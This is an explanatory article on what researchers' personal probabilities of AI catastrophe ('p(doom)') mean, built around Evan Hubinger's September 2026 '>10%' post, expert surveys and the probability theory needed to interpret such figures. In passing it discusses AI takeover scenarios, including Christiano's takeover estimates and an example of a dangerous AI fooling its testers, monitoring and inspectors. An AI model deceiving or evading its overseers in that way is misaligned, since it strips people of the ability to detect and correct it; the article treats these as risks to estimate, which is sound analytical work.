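# What individual researchers' AI risk probabilities mean and how they should be reported

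## What is a researcher's personal probability of AI catastrophe?

A researcher's personal probability of AI catastrophe is their estimate, usually given as a percentage, of how likely AI is to cause a disaster for humanity as a whole. It is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". People usually mean an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. AI researchers have shared these estimates for years, mostly among themselves, but in September 2026 one such number reached a very large audience.

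### The Hubinger post

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted the sentence from his reply that made headlines: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best, but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and was not clearly on track to get one.

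He also wrote that the risk from present models is low. His worry was AI that builds smarter versions of itself, which he said was "happening faster than we thought", according to Sky News text carried by the British radio station Gaydio. GDN Online pointed out that he did not explain how AI systems would wipe people out. His ">10%" is also only a lower bound. Somebody who privately thought 12% or 60% could have written it, though most readers will have assumed a figure near 10%.

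Fortune (2026) counted this as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over AI safety since 2023, and listed Hubinger's public backing as part of what set it apart. GDN Online reported that his post had more than 10 million views. Within a day, the British politician Darren Jones had cited him in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI, addressed to the prime minister and the heads of the UN and the OECD.

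Some news reports changed Hubinger's estimate slightly. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, kept the "over". Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped it, and her summary added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's sentence. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* combined his statement that AI *could* kill all humans with his next sentence, which put *it* above 10%. Read literally, a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone is a weaker claim than a 10% chance that it does. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, departed furthest from the original, reporting that the researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance", which could mean one in ten or one in ten billion.

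### How far apart the public numbers lie

Hubinger's figure is not unusual among people who publish one. Scribner collected several for Axios, which published others in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, an explainer for newcomers to AI safety, includes some older ones.

| Who | Number | What it covers, as reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
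| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "doom", no period given | Scribner |
| Elon Musk | about 20% | "doom", no period given | Scribner |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | 10–20% | human extinction | Axios |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 20% | most humans die within 10 years of the building of powerful AI | *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* |
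| Katja Grace, AI researcher | 19% | "doom", including some outcomes short of extinction | *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | all humans killed within a decade | Axios |
| Ben Garfinkel, AI governance researcher | 0.4% | existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* |

The top figure is about 250 times the bottom one. Some of that gap reflects disagreement about the world, and some exists because hardly any two of these people gave a number for the same thing, as the third column shows.

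The table also leaves out everyone who declined to give a figure. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, said that any estimate is a wild guess and that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considered complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he credited Hubinger with naming a definite event. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, some serious researchers put the risk at effectively zero because they do not think the field is heading for the jump in capability that the warnings assume. People with views like these have little reason to publish a percentage, so a list of published percentages probably skews toward higher estimates. Surveys avoid part of this problem by asking many researchers the same question.

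People who are worried about AI don't always give a number. Christiano has published quite exact probabilities, but in September 2026 he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Whether a probability sounds extreme depends a good deal on who hears it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who was still making up his own mind, remarked that a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years "in some circles is not an extreme position" (Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*).

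### Where the term came from

The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write "p(doom)", in a 2009 comment on LessWrong. The "p" is standard notation for probability. LessWrong is the main online forum of the rationalist community, a loose movement of people interested in reasoning well and, from early on, in the dangers of AI. For more than a decade the term was shorthand among rationalists and AI researchers. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists, including Hinton, began to give figures in public.

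People sometimes credit the term "p(doom)" to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has warned of extinction by AI for about twenty years. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reports that he wished people would stop using it. He thought it filled the same psychological role as an older habit among his acquaintances, who used to swap made-up dates at parties for when advanced AI would arrive.

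A p(doom) of 20% means a 20% probability that the catastrophe happens and therefore an 80% probability that it doesn't, even though the word "doom" suggests something inevitable.

### Frequency, chance and belief

A percentage can describe different things. Suppose an airline loses six of the 1,000 suitcases it carries. That 0.6% is a *frequency*, the share of repeated cases in which something happened, and anyone with the records can check it.

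A fair die has a one-in-six probability of landing on four. This is a *physical chance*, a property of the die and its surroundings. It follows from the die's shape and the way it tumbles, so we can know it without a record of past throws, and it would hold even for a die that was thrown only once.

Suppose someone tosses a coin, catches it and covers it with a hand. The outcome is already settled, but a friend who has not looked should still put heads at 50%, while someone who has peeked puts it at 100% or 0%. Their percentages differ because one knows more than the other. These percentages are *degrees of belief*, which philosophers call credences and write on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

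Extinction by AI has no observed frequency on which to base a probability. Gold (2026) raised this objection in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, noting that nobody has observed such an event. Anyone alive to count past human extinctions would also necessarily count zero. A researcher can look for a wider class of similar cases, but the estimate then depends on the class. No new technology has killed all humans so far, while a great many species have died out after a more capable species arrived. Choosing between those two classes takes judgment, which almost entirely determines the estimate.

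A physical chance is no easier to determine. People can calculate the chances for a die because it is a simple, stable set-up that they understand. Whether AI kills everyone depends on what companies build, what governments forbid, and how future research turns out. The event may have a physical chance, but no one knows how to calculate it, so any value someone gave would be a statement of their belief about it.

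The remaining reading is a degree of belief, and people who use the term p(doom) mostly accept it. Another introductory explainer, *What is "p(doom)"?*, defines the number as a subjective probability, not the share of past cases in which doom occurred. Hinton, who had given his own estimate as 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". But a subjective probability need not be a wild guess, since it can rest on a lot of evidence or on almost none. A doctor who has examined a patient has a better-supported estimate than a stranger in the waiting room, even if both say 10%.

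Press comparisons blurred the difference between a researcher's personal probability and a forecast based on past records. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* noted under its headline that the figure was just below the New York Jets' odds of reaching the 2026 playoffs. Sports forecasters produce those odds every season, using records from many earlier seasons, and find out within months how accurate they were. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety giving a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Readers would assume that estimate drew on decades of crash statistics. Hubinger had no comparable data, and Axios observed that inside an AI lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

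### Working with the numbers

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given that another is true. The probability of catastrophe given superintelligence, written P(catastrophe | superintelligence), leaves aside whether anyone builds superintelligence at all. To get the plain probability of both together, multiply:

$$P(\text{superintelligence and catastrophe}) = P(\text{superintelligence}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{superintelligence})$$

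Someone who gives superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within the decade, and catastrophe a 25% chance if it does, gets a total probability of 0.40 × 0.25 = 10%. Someone else who thinks superintelligence is 80% likely but only 12.5% likely to end in catastrophe gets the same 10%, even though they disagree about both probabilities. Maxwell's added condition matters because it introduces another probability to multiply. If the 10% held only "without proper safeguards", and the safeguards had an even chance of being in place, that branch would contribute just 5% to the total.

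*Odds* compare the probability that something happens with the probability that it doesn't: p / (1 − p). For 10% this is 0.10 / 0.90, or 1 to 9. For 25% it is 1 to 3, and for Garfinkel's 0.4% it is 1 to 249. Odds are commonly used in betting, and they also make differences near 0% and 100% easier to see. For example, 99% and Yampolskiy's 99.99% differ by less than one percentage point, but the corresponding odds are 99 to 1 and 9,999 to 1.

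*Calibration* is how closely a person's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of fifty claims and five come true, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If fifteen come true, the real frequency was 30% and the forecasts were much too low. A single claim can't show whether someone is well calibrated, because a 10% probability is consistent with the claim coming true or not.

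The *Brier score* of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does. Over many claims of which one in ten comes true, a forecaster who always gives 10% averages 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. One who always gives 30% averages 0.13, and one who always gives 0.4% averages a little over 0.099. Researchers like the measure because forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really hold. But a forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known, and if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score it.

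### Belief, bet or signal

Even if a probability of AI catastrophe can only be a degree of belief, a figure posted on X may not report that belief faithfully. Hubinger's wording, "I personally think", suggests that he was reporting what he expects. The figure might instead be a *bet*, or an offer of one. Someone who means 10% should consider odds of 1 to 9 fair on either side. Or it might be a *signal*, something said for its effect on other people. Hubinger was replying publicly to a colleague who had just resigned, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN on AI, told the BBC that some of what he and Coxon wrote could be "PR and marketing". The Next Web thought it was more newsworthy that someone in his position would give the number under his own name than whether the number was correct.

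More than one of these readings can be true of the same estimate. A doctor who tells a smoker that she has a one-in-ten chance of a heart attack within the decade may believe it, be willing to bet on it, and have chosen when and how to say it to get her to quit.

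## Which event, period and conditions does the number cover?

The smoker knows that her one-in-ten chance is of a heart attack within a decade, but she may not know whether the doctor assumed she would keep smoking. People who give probabilities of AI catastrophe usually leave more unstated. Hubinger was more specific than most, since he named an outcome (AI kills all humans) and a period (the next decade). But he didn't say how fast he expects AI to progress, what he assumes companies and governments will do about the danger, or how much he relied on other people's judgment.

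King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, complained that people who leave out such details think they disagree about doom when they may really disagree about whether today's language models can ever lead to human-level AI, or whether superintelligence would be hard to align. Here the speakers have different events in mind, whereas wording can change people's answers even when the event stays the same.

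### The outcome

"Doom" covers both extinction and a loss of control that people survive. *Taboo P(doom)*, an online discussion of the term, describes two people with the same p(doom). One imagines AI stripping humans for their atoms. The other imagines a slow loss of power in which nobody dies and everyone may live very well, but humanity misses out on almost all the good it could have achieved. The two would probably favor different responses.

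Some forecasting studies define catastrophe very strictly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes a study that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The "concerned" group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The "skeptical" group, mainly superforecasters selected for their accurate forecasts on short-run questions, gave 0.12%. Jhrosenberg, one of the organizers, explained that the catastrophe had to be either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. A permanent AI dictatorship over eight billion well-fed people would not count. Someone who mainly fears that outcome would have to give a low number in this study but could give a high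 one under a broader definition without changing their mind.

Other studies ask about lesser disasters. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explained that his team's earlier forecasting tournament asked separately about extinction and about "catastrophic risk", meaning the death of at least 10% of the world's population (roughly 800 million people) within five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a much lower threshold for a catastrophe: more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy.

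The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses an even lower threshold. It reports the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the general public. One question was about a "major harm event", in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Any loss over $100 billion would therefore count as a major harm event in this study and a catastrophe in the other.

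The median expert on the panel gave a major harm event a 62% chance of happening by 2050. Experts' median probability that a tenth of humanity would die by then was 5%, even if AI progresses rapidly. A journalist could accurately report from this survey either that experts think an AI disaster is more likely than not or that they think it is quite unlikely. The choice of event can also reverse which group looks more worried. Most of the skeptics in the 22-person study were superforecasters, but superforecasters' median for the major harm event was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public.

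### The cause

A catastrophe might come from AI that escapes human control, from people who use AI as a weapon, from an accident, or from a war that AI made more destructive or more likely. One commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* said his biggest problem with the term "p(doom)" is that it can refer to an AI takeover, to human extinction, or to human extinction *because of* an AI takeover, and those have different probabilities.

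It isn't always clear whether AI caused a disaster. The panel asked for the probability of a catastrophe directly caused by AI and then for one from any cause. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave 10% for the first and 15% for the second by 2100. In their written reasons, some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others disagreed and considered the other dangers substantial risks even without AI. Suppose that in 2060 two countries go to war after their generals follow bad advice from AI systems, and a billion people die. Two forecasters could agree on how likely that war is and still give different probabilities of an AI catastrophe, because only one of them would blame the AI.

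### Christiano's separate numbers

People kept asking Paul Christiano for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI. He dealt with several of these ambiguities in a 2023 post, "My views on 'doom'", by answering several versions of the question. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces his list of answers, in which "powerful AI" means AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete.

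| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter AI that they build does so later | 7% |
| **AI takeover of either kind** (15 + 7) | **22%** |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die for another reason, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| **Most humans die within 10 years of the building of powerful AI** (11 + 9) | **20%** |
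| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| **Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within 10 years of the building of powerful AI** (22 + 9 + 15) | **46%** |

Anyone looking for Christiano's p(doom) could fairly quote 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%. The 20% is his probability that most humans die, by which he meant more than half, so it isn't an estimate of extinction, although it often appears beside other people's extinction estimates. His list also shows that he expected most people to survive in about half of the takeovers, which a single number would not have shown.

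Christiano's probabilities for takeover (22%) and mass death (20%) can't simply be added, because they both include an 11% probability that both happen. When calculating the 46%, he avoided counting those futures twice by adding only the 9% probability of mass death without a takeover.

These numbers are old, and he never presented them as precise. He wrote that on different days he might say 33%, 50% or 66% for the same thing, and that readers should treat the figures as having "0.5 significant figures". Only the 15% had much to do with his job. The list is still a useful model because readers who disagree with him can point to the specific row they dispute.

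### The period

Christiano's ten-year period starts when somebody builds powerful AI, while Hubinger's started in September 2026. If powerful AI arrives in 2045, Christiano's period will run until 2055, long after Hubinger's ends in 2036. Other people give no period. According to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) to mean the chance that AI ever kills everyone.

The simplest way to compare different periods is to assume that the risk is the same every year. Call the yearly risk *h*. Humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − *h*, and through ten years with probability (1 − *h*)¹⁰. If the risk over a decade is 10%, then

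$$(1-h)^{10} = 0.90, \qquad h = 1 - 0.90^{1/10} \approx 0.0105$$

or about 1.05% a year. Over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, the same yearly risk adds up to 1 − 0.90^7.4, which is about 54%. Going the other way, someone who gives 10% for the whole period to 2100 is accepting only about 0.14% a year, or 1.4% over the next decade. So two people who both say "10%" can differ more than sevenfold about the coming decade. And over an unlimited period, any constant yearly risk, however small, eventually adds up to nearly 100%.

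An estimate for one period can't be converted into an estimate for another unless the speaker also explains when they think the danger will come, because there is no good reason to think the risk is constant. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2030, and thinks nearly all the danger comes in the first few years after it is built, might give 10% for the next decade and 11% for the century. Someone who thinks present language models are a dead end, but that human-level AI will be hard to align, would give a number close to zero for 2030 and could give a very high one for 2100.

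### What the number assumes about AI progress

Suppose two people each give a 10% chance of catastrophe from superintelligence. One multiplies a 50% chance that superintelligence is built by a 20% chance of catastrophe if it is. The other treats superintelligence as certain and gives catastrophe a 10% chance. When a company announces that it has built superintelligence, the first person's estimate rises to 20% and the second person's stays at 10%.

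The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked about this directly. In the survey of May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute counted an event as a global AI-related catastrophe if more than a tenth of humanity died within a five-year period. Forecasters gave one set of probabilities for a world of slow progress, where AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. They gave another for rapid progress, where by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The medians for the experts were:

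| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In these estimates, rapid progress makes the catastrophe about five times as likely by 2050 and by 2100, and about twelve times as likely by 2030. Optimists and pessimists both said this was mainly because fast progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed more about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first.

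The forecasts in each column are conditional on that column's scenario. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would give an overall probability of 6% by 2100. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objected to the wording in the panel's first wave, where the slowest scenario already amounted to AI at or near human level. On that wording, we would learn little from the "slow" answers about a world in which progress nearly stops.

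The table allows one fair comparison with Hubinger, despite the different definitions. If AI kills everyone within a decade, it also kills more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2050. Hubinger gives the first event a probability of over 10%, so he must give the panel's event over 10% too. The median expert on the panel gave it 5% by 2050, and only on the assumption that progress is rapid. Hubinger is therefore more worried than the median expert, and the different definitions can't explain the gap.

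### What the number assumes about countermeasures

The doctor's estimate would probably fall if the smoker quit. Similarly, the probability of an AI catastrophe depends on what people do to prevent one, but most published numbers come with no statement about those efforts. A commenter on King's post objected that this omission makes the risk look like a constant of physics, when it could rise or fall quite dramatically depending on how people respond.

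Hubinger's ">10%" could be his estimate if nobody finds a plan for aligning superintelligence within the decade, or it could already account for a good chance that somebody does. In the second case, his estimate for a world without a plan must be higher. The difference matters to a government deciding whether to act.

Christiano told readers that his numbers took realistic efforts at prevention into account. With no policy effort to avoid a takeover, he would perhaps put the probability of one at 50% instead of 22%. But he thought "no effort" was seriously ambiguous, because companies would presumably still fix some problems just to have a working product, and it is hard to separate that work from policy effort.

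Yudkowsky wanted people to give "action-conditional doom", his term for a probability of doom under each course of action. He suggested it would be even better for them to name the minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. That would tell listeners more about how a person thinks the danger works, but the person would still need to specify a target probability. One commenter asked whether the policy was supposed to reduce the probability of extinction to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. Without an answer, two people who agree about everything else could name very different policies.

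### Estimates for specific failures

Researchers can ask about specific risks rather than about doom in general. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, ranging from discrimination and fraud to AI that pursues its own goals. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025.

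For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. They did this once assuming "business as usual", where nobody adds further measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", where organizations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

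Under business as usual, the average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons development. Cyberattacks and weapons ranked second, at 21.0%. With pragmatic mitigations, both of these averages fell to about 12%. Five risks still stayed above 10% with those mitigations, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

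Much of the gap between these numbers and the panel's 1% by 2030 comes from how the event is defined. Here, a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the rise of a total surveillance state would each be enough, so the 21.5% is not the experts' probability that AI kills a million people. The figures are also averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas the panel reported medians. Saeri and colleagues add that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry more than other experts do. They deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. Comparisons between risks are probably more reliable than the estimate for any one risk, although each risk had its own group of 34 to 163 raters.

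### Why the failures can't be added up

It is tempting to add the 24 probabilities to get a total. But 18 risks at 10% or more already come to at least 180%, and no probability can exceed 100%. For two events *A* and *B*, the correct rule is

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B)$$

Adding the two probabilities double-counts every future in which both catastrophes happen, so the last term subtracts one of those counts. The two highest risks in the study overlap a good deal. An AI system helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the two catastrophes never happened together, the chance of at least one would be 21.5% + 21.0% = 42.5%. If they were independent, so that one happening didn't change the probability of the other, it would be about 38%. If the second happened only along with the first,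 it would be 21.5%. We can't tell from the separate probabilities which of these is right.

With more risks, the range gets much wider. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If all eighteen were the same catastrophe under different names, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results as a high probability of at least one catastrophe, since they didn't ask for the combined probability and the outcomes are likely correlated.

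Multiplying probabilities goes wrong in a similar way. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if a company's tests, its monitoring and a government inspection all miss the same dangerous AI, and each misses such an AI 10% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. But an AI that has fooled its testers is probably good at fooling people in general. If it then has a 50% chance of getting past the monitoring and, after that, an 80% chance of getting past the inspection, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4%, forty times as high.

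Nuclear engineers have worked on this sort of problem since the 1970s. They draw a fault tree, a diagram of how small failures combine into a large one, and assign a probability to each part. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the method doesn't carry over easily to AI because it assumes engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, and with AI they mostly can't. One alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each step explicitly depends on what happened at earlier steps. Experts still have to supply many of those probabilities, and they find it hard to estimate them well.

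### Independent impressions and double counting

Two people who agree on the event, the period and every condition can still mean different things by their numbers. One may be reporting what their own reasoning suggests, while the other may have adjusted their number after hearing what other people think.

Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, defined an independent impression as what you would believe about something if you weren't updating your beliefs because other people disagree. You can still use their reasons, but not the fact that they hold a view or how trustworthy they seem. *Independent impression*, a short reference entry, contrasts this with an all-things-considered belief, which allows for deferring to others. It traces the idea to a reader of the blog Overcoming Bias, who regretted that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they had factored in everyone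 else's.

Both kinds of number are useful. People who have to act should normally use their all-things-considered view, because other people may have noticed something they missed. But anyone collecting opinions needs to know which kind they are getting.

Suppose Ana, Ben and a reader all start by giving catastrophe a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9. Ana then runs an experiment, and the result is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that isn't. She multiplies her odds by three, getting 3 to 9, or 25%. Ben hasn't looked at any evidence, but he trusts Ana and moves to 25% as well. The reader hears that two researchers say 25%. If she assumes that they found separate evidence, she multiplies her odds by three twice and gets 9 to 9, or 50%. She should be at 25%, because there was only one experiment. If a third researcher also adopted Ana's estimate, the same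 mistake would take the reader to 27 to 9, or 75%.

If Ben had reported his independent impression, he would have said 10%, and the reader would have known that he had nothing to add. If he had run a separate experiment with an equally strong result, the reader would have been right to conclude 50%. The reader can't tell from "25%" alone whether Ben ran his own experiment.

Averaging makes the error smaller but doesn't remove it. Suppose Cara, working alone, arrives at 5%. The average of the three independent impressions (25%, 10% and 5%) is about 13%. The average of the numbers the reader hears (25%, 25% and 5%) is about 18%, because Ana's experiment counts twice.

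Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado, who study how people reason about evidence, warn that overlooking this kind of dependence can start a chain reaction of double counting. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that something similar was already happening with predictions of when advanced AI will arrive. Many people had a date, but few seemed to have worked one out themselves. He worried that everyone was treating everyone else's date as an independent impression, when all the dates might come from the same ten or so people.

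The same could easily be true of probabilities of catastrophe, and some people may be repeating a number they have read. In the Delphi study, the 272 experts saw each other's answers before giving their final ones, so their final answers aren't 272 independent pieces of evidence. Hubinger's ">10%" and the 10–25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the company where Hubinger works, may also rest partly on the same research and conversations.

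## Is the number a degree of belief?

When people call p(doom) a degree of belief, they rely, often without knowing it, on a theory from the late 1920s. Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, worked it out independently. According to this theory, Hubinger and Amodei could reasonably have come away with different probabilities even if they had seen exactly the same research.

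### Probability as one person's belief

Gillies recounts in *The subjective theory* that the two discoveries came close together. Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, but it came out only in 1931, the year after he died. De Finetti had a full account ready by April 1928 and published first, in 1930. He seems not to have read Ramsey until after 1937.

Ramsey was arguing against the economist John Maynard Keynes, who thought that a logical relation between the evidence and a claim fixes how strongly a rational person should believe the claim. Ramsey replied that he couldn't perceive any such relations, and he suspected that nobody else could either, since people agreed so little about them. In his theory and de Finetti's, two perfectly reasonable people with the same evidence can believe a claim to different degrees. A probability of rain tomorrow is therefore always a particular person's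 probability.

Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)* reprints part of a 1974 preface in which de Finetti wrote "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" and classed objective probability with fairies and witches. He meant that probability describes a person's uncertainty, as with the covered coin. Someone who hasn't looked up the 2,001st digit of π can give a 10% probability that it is a seven, even though the answer follows from pure mathematics.

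If a probability is a strength of belief, there has to be some way to measure it. Ramsey considered using the strength of the feeling that comes with a belief, but rejected this because people often feel nothing about the things they are surest of. Gillies, for example, firmly believes that a slice of bread will nourish him and not poison him, but he has no particular feeling about it as he eats. Ramsey concluded that the degree of a belief is roughly how far we are prepared to act on it. For example, a person who walks to the station is, in a sense, betting that the train will run.

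Actual bets are easier to measure than everyday actions like walking to the station. Suppose a psychologist asks Ben to name a price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow. After he names it, she decides whether he must buy the ticket or sell it. He would name a low price if he knew he would be buying, and a high one if he knew he would be selling. Since he doesn't know, his safest course is to name the price he considers fair. If that is 30p, his degree of belief in rain is 30%. This method is harder to apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the money.

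### The sure-loss argument

Ben could name any prices he liked, but some combinations would guarantee him a loss. Suppose he will pay 30p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 80p for a ticket that pays £1 if it stays dry. He buys both for £1.10. Exactly one of them must win, so he gets £1 back and loses 10p whether or not it rains. A "Dutch book" is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) has the same example with prices of 50 and 60 cents.

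Prices that are too low cause the same trouble. If Ben values the tickets at 30p and 50p, a bookmaker buys both from him for 80p, and Ben has to pay out £1. In general, suppose that exactly one of several outcomes must happen, that Ben's prices for them are *q*₁ to *q*ₙ (as fractions of the payout), and that each ticket pays the same amount *S*. A bookmaker who sells him the whole set gains

$$G = S\,(q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_n - 1)$$

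whichever outcome occurs. If the prices add up to more than 1, the bookmaker sells. If they add up to less, the bookmaker buys. Only when they add up to exactly 1 can Ben avoid a certain loss. De Finetti called degrees of belief *coherent* if no set of bets at the matching prices guarantees a loss.

The argument also covers conditional probabilities, which matter because many people build up their p(doom) by multiplying them. Imagine a football fan who gives her team a 40% chance of reaching the cup final and a 25% chance of winning if it gets there. Multiplying gives 10%, but she feels optimistic and says that the team has a 20% chance of winning the cup. A bookmaker can now offer her three bets at her own prices:

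- She buys, for 20p, a ticket that pays £1 if the team wins the cup.
- She sells, for 25p, a ticket that pays £1 if the team wins the final, and returns the 25p if the team doesn't reach it.
- She sells, for 10p, a ticket that pays 25p if the team reaches the final (10p is 40% of 25p).

| What happens | First bet | Second bet | Third bet | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team wins the cup | +80p | −75p | −15p | −10p |
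| The team loses the final | −20p | +25p | −15p | −10p |
| The team misses the final | −20p | 0p | +10p | −10p |

She loses 10p on £1, the difference between the 20% she gave and the 10% her other answers imply. Gillies proves the general result, which he calls the Ramsey–De Finetti theorem, that a person's betting prices are coherent if and only if they obey the rules of probability.

An obvious objection is that Ben can refuse to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* adds that he may never meet a clever bookmaker, and that a careless one might take the wrong side of the bets and give him a certain profit. So incoherence doesn't necessarily cost anyone money. Ramsey and de Finetti saw incoherence more as a kind of inconsistency. Ben puts two different values on the same thing when he pays £1.10 for two tickets that are together worth exactly £1.

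De Finetti eventually gave up on betting and turned to scoring rules. One of these, the Brier score, shows the same fault with no money involved. If Ben gives rain 30% and dry weather 80%, his two scores add up to 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13 if it rains and 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13 if it doesn't. With the coherent pair 25% and 75%, he would have scored 1.125 or 0.125, which is lower, and therefore better, in both cases.

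### What coherence leaves open

A person's probabilities can be coherent with no evidence behind them, because coherence only requires that the numbers fit together. Suppose one person gives an AI catastrophe a 0.1% probability and no catastrophe 99.9%, while another gives 90% and 10%. Both pairs add up to 100%, so no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from either person. Someone could even choose a p(doom) at random and be coherent, as long as they adjusted their other probabilities to fit.

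A good forecaster also needs to know the subject. De Finetti used to have his students put probabilities on the results of Italian football matches, and he invited the porter to join in. The porter nearly always did best, because he knew more about football than anyone else there.

Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, quotes the worry that a theory like de Finetti's encourages the view that "anything goes", a suspicion found particularly among physicists and forensic scientists. De Finetti (1951) gave a partial answer in *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability*. He pointed out that people may start with very different opinions, but under mild conditions their conclusions move closer together as their shared experience grows.

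For AI, that would take a lot of experience. Suppose the 0.1% person (odds of 1 to 999) and the 90% person (9 to 1) both see a result as strong as Ana's, which triples their odds. They move to about 0.3% and 96%. After ten such independent results, they would be at about 98% and more than 99.99%, close enough to agree for most practical purposes. But nobody has ten such results, and the two people would also have to agree on how much each one should change their odds.

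De Finetti also warned against treating ignorance as if it were a particular probability. Not knowing the temperature, he wrote, isn't the same as believing that it is zero degrees. Someone who says 50% because they have no idea whether AI will cause a catastrophe has still said that a catastrophe is as likely as not, which is as specific an opinion as 3% or 80%.

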